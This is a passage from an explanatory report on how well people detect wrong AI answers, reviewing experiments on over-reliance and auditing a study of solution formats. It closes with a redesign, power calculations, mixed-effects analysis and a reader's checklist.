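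- Committing to an answer can change how people treat the AI's. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure followed less poor advice when they had answered first. Adding a group that sees the AI's answer straight away shows how much the procedure itself matters.

### When people research the AI's answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues used an answer-first design in their main experiment, which gave people far more time to check than most studies do. They hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork to answer 48 two-option questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For every question, the freelancers went through the same steps:

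1. They set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and moved the slider again.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and set the slider a final time.

A random half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of two similar verbs.

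GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After roughly 16 hours of research per person, the freelancers were right on 74% without the suggested research questions and 73% with them, so they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. On average, research made them more confident in both right and wrong answers from GPT-4, though their confidence rose less for the wrong ones.

A well-calibrated researcher would, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer as evidence came in. Recchia and colleagues blame the freelancers' failure to do so on confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. In their written reasons, freelancers often treated finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as evidence for it. The suggested questions were little help. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the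 right answer.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. Only 12 of the 48 questions had a wrong AI answer. Apart from ten people the researchers recruited separately, everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. The online material may itself mislead laypeople on these questions, and a randomised group that researched them without seeing an AI answer could have tested that.

### Showing arguments for both sides

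If one-sided support makes people agree, one possible remedy is to show the case against the answer too. Recchia and colleagues tried this in their earlier experiment with 192 people from Prolific. Each person answered four questions by chatting with GPT-3.5, which answered three correctly and one incorrectly. Half the participants first read an argument for each option.

| | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
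| Chat only | 69% |
| Arguments for both options, then chat | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

The difference between the two groups was not significant overall. But when GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < .001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and it included one wrong GPT-3.5 answer per person. They also could not fully control what GPT-3.5 said next. Of the 72 people whose final answer was right when GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong, 20 had a conversation in which it supported the right answer.

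In the fact-checking study, people who read arguments for and against were 21 points more accurate when ChatGPT was wrong than people who read a single explanation, but 14 points less accurate when it was right. If agreeing with ChatGPT's verdict counts as acceptance, d′ is about 0.75 for both formats, while c moves from −0.76 with a single explanation to −0.23 with both arguments. The second argument therefore made people less inclined to agree but no better at telling when they should. The d′ and c values come from group averages, and people who read both arguments did not see ChatGPT's verdict.

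A model can argue well for a false claim. For example, one claim ranked Joe Torre third in career wins among baseball managers, but he was fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the false ranking and cited Wikipedia, while its argument against gave the correct one. A reader without the Wikipedia article has to choose between two confident statements.

Bansal and colleagues showed the opposing case only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but they were no more accurate overall. They also had to find the right answer to benefit from doubting the AI's.

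### When more agreement would help

People can also accept the AI's answers too rarely, as they did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. In the fact-checking study, people with explanations were right 74% of the time, but they would have been right 78% of the time if they had always copied ChatGPT's verdict. They followed most of its mistakes and overruled it on 13% of the claims it got right.

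In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants judged whether statements were true after seeing the AI's probability that they were. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so someone who followed a rating of 95% would be right 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants were significantly less accurate than if they had followed it, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much and less because they distrusted the AI.

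The best arrangement let the AI decide alone when it was confident and left the uncertain statements to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those remaining statements barely improved their accuracy. When people had to make every decision, seeing the probability helped, and a signal with three levels worked about as well as the full range.

A format that makes people agree more with a calibrated and confident AI will make them more accurate, so higher acceptance is not a fault in itself. But the format will also lead them to accept more of the AI's confident mistakes.

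### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong AI answers partly because they choose to avoid the effort of checking. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, many people will do neither, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving.

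Five studies with 731 people tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Unaided people had scored 83.5% in pilots, so blind agreement would not have raised accuracy. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. They were also more accurate overall, so they had not just become suspicious of every suggestion. A later study with 114 people found the same reduction in wrong suggestions accepted. In the easy and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference.

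Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help when the task is hard, but that claim needs an interaction test, as the comparison of experts and novices did. Their model estimates that the path reduced over-reliance by 1.7 in hard mazes and 0.9 in medium ones, a difference of about one standard error. The evidence that the path helped in hard mazes is strong, but there is much less evidence that it helped more there than in medium ones.

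The form of the explanation had a clearer effect. People who saw the path as a written list of moves ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw it highlighted, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. When the interface coloured the part of the path beyond the wall blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 7%.

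Mazes are a favourable case because the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visibly impossible path. Wrong answers from language models don't always come with a visible error, as in the argument about Joe Torre.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation can help a person and an AI do better together than either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They suggest, but did not run, a variation on the maze experiment in which the task is to find the nearest of three exits. They expect that highlighting a path to one exit would not help, because it shows that the exit is reachable but not that it is nearest. Showing the shortest path to each exit should help, because the person can compare them.

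Fok and Weld's evidence from earlier studies is weaker than it looks. They class five comparisons as allowing verification. One is the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where people may have deferred to the AI on what they didn't know. Another used the trivia game Quiz Bowl, and a paper Fok and Weld co-wrote with Bansal and others lists that study among those where the AI did better alone.

### What the conflicting results have in common

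The two question-answering experiments show most clearly what separates support that sharpens judgement from support that only wins agreement. These changes come from the averages in the tables above:

| Change in support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking study: passages added to the bare claim | +18 points | −5 points |
| Fact-checking study: explanation instead of passages | +8 points | +19 points |
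| Fact-checking study: arguments for and against instead of one explanation | −14 points | −21 points |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation added | +9 points | +7 points |
| Kim and colleagues: sources added | +4 points | −8 points |

(For the fact-checking study, an accepted answer is one where the judge's verdict matched ChatGPT's, whether or not the judge had seen it.)

People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones only when they received material from outside the AI's own argument. Acceptance of wrong answers fell 5 points with passages, which could be chance, and 8 points with sources, which is more than three standard errors. The highlighted path fits this pattern, because people could compare it with the walls of the maze.

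Access to the whole internet was not enough for the freelancers, because they had to find the relevant evidence themselves and often lacked the knowledge to interpret it. The written maze path contained everything needed to expose a mistake, but following it took too much effort. The highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI's verdict, and they can look just as reasonable when that verdict is wrong.

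The results make sense together if a format has to meet two conditions. The support for a wrong answer must differ from the support for a right one in a way this kind of judge can recognise, and noticing the difference must take less effort than solving the problem. A pilot can test the conditions separately by giving a few judges unlimited time and good pay to sort right answers from wrong ones using the format. If they fail, the support doesn't contain a sign of error they can use, and the designer has to change its content. If they succeed but judges under ordinary conditions still accept the wrong answers, the designer should make the sign easier to see, as the blue path did.

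## Auditing and redesigning a published format comparison

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, a 2026 conference paper, Runtao Zhou and colleagues compared four ways of showing a solution to a school maths problem. They recruited 129 undergraduates through class announcements at two US universities, gave each person ten solutions in a single format, and analysed the results of 125. Plain text showed all the steps at once, and interactive text revealed them one by one. The third format turned the solution into pseudo-code that participants could step through line by line, and the fourth drew it as a diagram, with quantities as nodes and operations as links.

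Judges marked each solution as correct or incorrect. If they chose "incorrect", they also typed the number of the faulty step.

| | Plain text | Interactive text | Pseudo-code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step located | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that interactive formats help people check an AI's reasoning. Participants were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The study has strengths that many others lack. All four formats drew their content from one tagged file, the step containing each planted error was known, and the solutions came from a pool of 500.

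### Nine wrong solutions in every ten

Each judge saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. A judge who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than the average score in any format.

The accuracy figures still put limits on the false acceptance rate, F. If H is the share of right solutions that judges accept, then:

F = 1 − (accuracy − 0.1 × H) / 0.9

H has to be between 0 and 1, so F was between 18% and 29% with plain text and between 5% and 16% with the diagram. These ranges don't overlap, so this group of judges accepted fewer wrong solutions with the diagram, however many right ones they accepted. The ranges for interactive text (10–22%) and pseudo-code (8–19%) overlap slightly with the range for plain text.

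But judges may have accepted fewer wrong solutions only because the diagram made them more suspicious. In this invented example, judges have the same sensitivity (d′ of 1.7) with both formats and differ only in how readily they accept a solution:

| | Plain text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 28% | 13% |
| Right solutions rejected | 13% | 28% |
| Accuracy when nine in ten are wrong | 73.5% | 85.5% |
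| Accuracy when half are wrong | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The third row almost exactly matches the published results, although the diagram did nothing to help judges tell right from wrong.

The data on right solutions could rule this out, but there are too few. Each format had about 31 judges who each saw one right solution, so its false rejection rate comes from only about 31 judgements. If 3 of 31 judges rejected the right solution, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 25%. If 6 did, it would be 19%, with an interval from 9% to 36%. In the invented example, about four judges reject the right solution with plain text and nine with the diagram, and Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.21. The paper shows the results for right solutions only in an appendix chart.

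Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted every judge to see all nine types of error, and a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people. But researchers can rotate the types across judges so that each judge sees only some of them. Judges also averaged about a minute per solution, so 18 would have taken about 20 minutes.

### Locating the faulty step

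The best evidence against blanket rejection is that judges with the diagram also located the faulty step more often, 85.2% of the time against 66.1% without it. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a judge who named a step at random would pick the faulty one 14–25% of the time. In the invented example, the diagram makes judges reject 15 more of every hundred wrong solutions. Guessing the step on those 15 would add two to four correct locations per hundred, far short of the published 19-point gap.

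The paper doesn't make clear whether these percentages cover all the wrong solutions or only those that judges rejected, since judges named a step only after pressing "incorrect". The diagram group located errors more often in either case. If the percentages cover only rejected solutions, judges located the error in at most 54% of all wrong solutions with plain text and at least 72% with the diagram. If they cover all wrong solutions, the diagram group must have rejected at least 85.2% of them, and its overall accuracy then implies that it also rejected at least 11% of the right ones.

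So the diagram group probably found more errors, but the number of false alarms is unknown. The result may not carry over to other materials, because Lim and colleagues found that plain step-by-step text was among the best formats for locating errors, although none of the formats they tested was interactive.

### Judges, problems and added features

The problems were meant for children in grades 3 to 8, and every judge had taken a maths course beyond high school. There was no time limit, so many judges could have solved the problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues reply that checking differs from solving, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. That is a fair defence of using able judges, who were still far from perfect, scoring 73.5% with plain text. But without an answer-only condition, the study can't show whether any of the formats improved on giving the answer alone.

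The interactive versions also placed the problem beside the solution, summarised the key quantities and gave each quantity its own colour. Any of these features could have produced the gain. Judges rated the features afterwards, and in the diagram group the layout, the summary and the colours each got a neutral or positive rating from 85% of judges. Such ratings cannot show how much each feature contributed to the gain.

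### Statistics that cannot all be right

The paper reports the same Kruskal–Wallis statistic, 13.12 (p = 0.004), for accuracy, locating errors and time. This test ranks all the judges on an outcome and checks whether some formats tend to rank higher than others. Three different outcomes would hardly ever give the same value to two decimal places, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. The result for time is the least believable, because the averages differed by at most 7 seconds, individual times had a standard deviation of about 40 seconds, and no two formats differed significantly. The study's project page still advertises "10.5% faster verification".

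The paper reports an impossible Mann–Whitney U statistic, 300.8, for one of its follow-up tests. U is the number of pairs of judges, one from each format, in which the judge from the first format scored higher, with ties counting as half. It must therefore be a whole or half number.

None of this shows that the averages are wrong. The researchers also rightly compared judges' overall scores instead of treating the 310 judgements per format as independent. The U values show this, because values between 150 and 325 are only possible with about 31 scores per group.

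### A redesign

The redesign tests whether a diagram helps undergraduates tell right solutions from wrong ones better than text with the same information.

| Decision | Published study | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Error share | 9 of 10 solutions | 10 of 20 solutions |
| Problems | Grades 3 to 8 | Problems on which pilot judges who see only the answer are right 55–65% of the time |
| Wrong solutions | Planted errors of nine types | A model's own errors, with the first faulty step marked by two experts |
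| Conditions | Plain text and three interactive formats | Answer only; plain text; text with summary and colours; diagram with summary and colours |
| Time | No limit | 30 minutes for all 20 solutions, with the time for each recorded |
| Pay | Volunteers from classes | A fixed fee plus the same bonus for every correct verdict |
| Main outcome | Accuracy | False acceptance and false rejection |

The redesign can use a model's own errors because every format can present the same wrong solution from a tagged file. Zhou and colleagues had a language model write the final interfaces. Ordinary software would be safer because it cannot reword a step or correct an error.

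The redesign needs 80 problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. The researchers divide them into four sets of 20 and make two lists from each set. One list shows the wrong solutions to problems 1–10 and the right solutions to problems 11–20, and the other list does the reverse. Each judge sees one list in one format, so nobody sees a problem twice. Every solution appears in every format. Psychologists use a similar design in reading experiments. In *Attention extends beyond single words in beginning readers*, every word appeared in all six conditions, but each participant saw it only once.

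### How many judges

Suppose the smallest improvement worth detecting is a fall in false acceptance from 30% to 20%. The usual formula for two proportions, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.2 and p̄ is their average, 0.25. The result is about 293 independent judgements of wrong solutions per format.

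Judgements by the same person are not independent. A trusting judge accepts many wrong solutions and a wary one accepts few, so ten verdicts from one person tell researchers less than ten verdicts from ten people. The within-judge correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's verdicts are. If each judge sees m wrong solutions, the required number grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

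With ten wrong solutions per judge and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the study needs about 557 judgements per format, or 56 judges. A correlation of 0.1 means that judges' true false acceptance rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points. A standard deviation of 25 points would correspond to a ρ of about 0.3.

| Wrong solutions per judge | Judges per format, ρ = 0.1 | Judges per format, ρ = 0.3 |
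|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293 | 293 |
| 5 | 83 | 129 |
| 10 | 56 | 109 |
| 20 | 43 | 99 |

Giving each judge more solutions soon stops helping. With ρ = 0.1, a study needs at least 30 judges per format even if each one judges thousands of solutions. By the same calculation, the published study's 279 judgements of wrong solutions per format gave about as much information as 155 independent ones, enough to detect a fall from 30% to about 16%.

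The formula also leaves out differences between problems. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* criticizes conventional power calculations for treating the materials as if they added no random variation. Suppose the diagram's effect on false acceptance varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 80 problems, this variation contributes a standard error of 1.7 points, alongside the 3.5 points from the judges, and power falls from 80% to about 72%. Increasing the number of judges to 72 per format, or nine per list, restores 80% power. With only nine problems, as in Lim and colleagues' error-detection task, the standard error from the problems alone would be 5 points, however many people took part.

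The full study therefore needs 288 judges and up to 144 hours of judging. It could also detect a rise in false rejection from 10% to about 18%. Testing two formats with 10% of the answers wrong would take far more people. If each judge sees two wrong solutions among 20, each format needs about 162 judges, before allowing for differences between problems.

Researchers can check such estimates by simulation. They generate a thousand artificial datasets with the expected effect and the expected variation between judges and problems, run the planned analysis on each, and count how often it detects the effect. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) used simulations to study human ratings of text written by language systems. They found that a common design, with three people rating each of 100 items, was underpowered for differences smaller than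 a fifth of the rating scale.

### Random effects for judges and problems

A regression with random effects allows for both kinds of variation. For wrong solutions, a simple version is:

probability that judge j accepts solution i = Φ(a + b × format + uⱼ + wᵢ)

The fixed effect b is the format's average effect, which the study is meant to estimate. The random effect uⱼ is how trusting judge j is compared with other judges, and wᵢ is how convincing solution i is compared with other solutions. The model assumes that each set of random effects is normally distributed and estimates its spread. Adding the correct solutions turns this into the regression for d′ and c.

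An analysis that ignores variation between judges can make chance differences look statistically significant. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran an earlier analysis of how offensive people find online comments. With random effects for comments only, people aged 25 to 29 rated comments 0.30 points lower than the reference group on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.045 and a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Adding random effects for the raters left the difference at 0.30 but raised the standard error to 0.159 and the p-value to 0.064. Every other significant effect also lost significance. Each person had rated about 50 comments, and the design effect formula gives an increase in standard error of that size when ρ is about 0.24.

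Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often this mistake produces false positives. They fitted a model to real ratings of automatic summaries, removed the differences between summarising systems from the model, and used it to generate artificial ratings. When only three people rated everything, standard tests found a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of 5%. With 60 people, the figure was still about 8%. Averaging each judge's results before testing also avoids the problem, if each judge or block of judges rates separate material.

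A format may also help with some problems more than others. Random slopes allow for this by letting b vary between problems. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* explains that omitting slopes that vary in reality produces too many false positives, while including slopes that hardly vary reduces power and can stop the software from finding a solution. In the redesign, the format's effect needs a slope for problems but not for judges, because each judge sees only one format.

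Researchers disagree about how many people should judge each item. Steen and Markert found that a fixed number of judgements gives more statistical power when each one is of a different item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends more people per item. Using a new item for each judgement suits material that costs almost nothing to produce, while adding people per item suits a dataset of fixed size. Wrong solutions with expert-marked errors are expensive, so the redesign has nine people judge each solution in each format.

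### Preregistration and multiple comparisons

Comparing four formats in pairs on three outcomes takes 18 tests. If no format had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 60%. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by correcting the comparisons between pairs of formats with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. They also tested each of the nine error types separately and found no significant difference between formats for any type. They suggest that the benefits extend across types of error, but with about 31 judgements per type and format, the tests could have missed large differences.

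The redesign has one main comparison, between the diagram and the text with the same summary and colours. The diagram succeeds only if false acceptance falls significantly and the confidence interval for false rejection rules out a rise of more than 8 points. These two tests need no correction for multiple testing because the diagram must pass both, though they would if passing either one were enough. Adding a second main comparison with a Bonferroni correction would require about 21% more judges.

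For secondary outcomes, such as time taken and errors located, researchers can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant findings that are false. This is less strict than a Bonferroni correction and suits results that a later study will test again.

Preregistration means publishing the study plan, with a date, before collecting data. It stops researchers from choosing the outcome, the exclusions or the model that gives the best result. Zhou and colleagues excluded four people with unusually short or long times after plotting everyone's times. The exclusions probably changed the results little, since removing a judge who scored 40 points below average moves a group's mean by only about 1.3 points. A preregistered exclusion rule would remove the doubt.

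The plan should also say how to simplify the statistical model if it does not converge. *Letter and word identification in the fovea and parafovea* describes a fixed order, dropping first the correlations between random effects, then the slopes for interactions, then the slopes with the least variance. Researchers can depart from the plan if they say so. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding*, for example, reports its deviations next to the methods and results they affect.

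### A checklist for readers

Standard reporting forms help only when researchers complete them. In *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of language models' grammar in Quebec French, the form's entry for statistical power still reads "a statistical power of X". Readers can ask these questions of any study that compares formats:

1. What share of the answers were wrong, and what would a judge score by giving the same verdict every time?
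2. Do the authors report false acceptance and false rejection separately, with the number of judgements behind each? With 100 independent judgements, the margin of error can be as large as 10 points.
3. Would the ranking of the formats change at the error share you expect in practice?
4. How accurate were similar judges with only the answer, and with everything the AI had?
5. Could the judges have solved the problems themselves? Do they resemble the people who will use the format?
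6. Did the researchers fix the exclusion rules in advance, and do they report how many judges each rule removed from each format?
7. Did the time limit allow judges to finish the longest format? How did the researchers score late answers?
8. Where did the wrong answers come from, and did every format contain the same errors?
9. Does every format state the same facts, apart from any that the researchers meant to test?
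10. Did acceptance of wrong answers fall, or did judges accept more answers of both kinds?
11. How many different judges and problems were there, and does the analysis allow for variation between both?
12. If the authors claim that a format helps one group more than another, did they test the interaction?
13. How many comparisons did they make, which one did they name in advance, and did they correct for the rest?
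14. Do the printed numbers make sense? Look for identical statistics for different outcomes, and for percentages that no whole number of judgements could produce.
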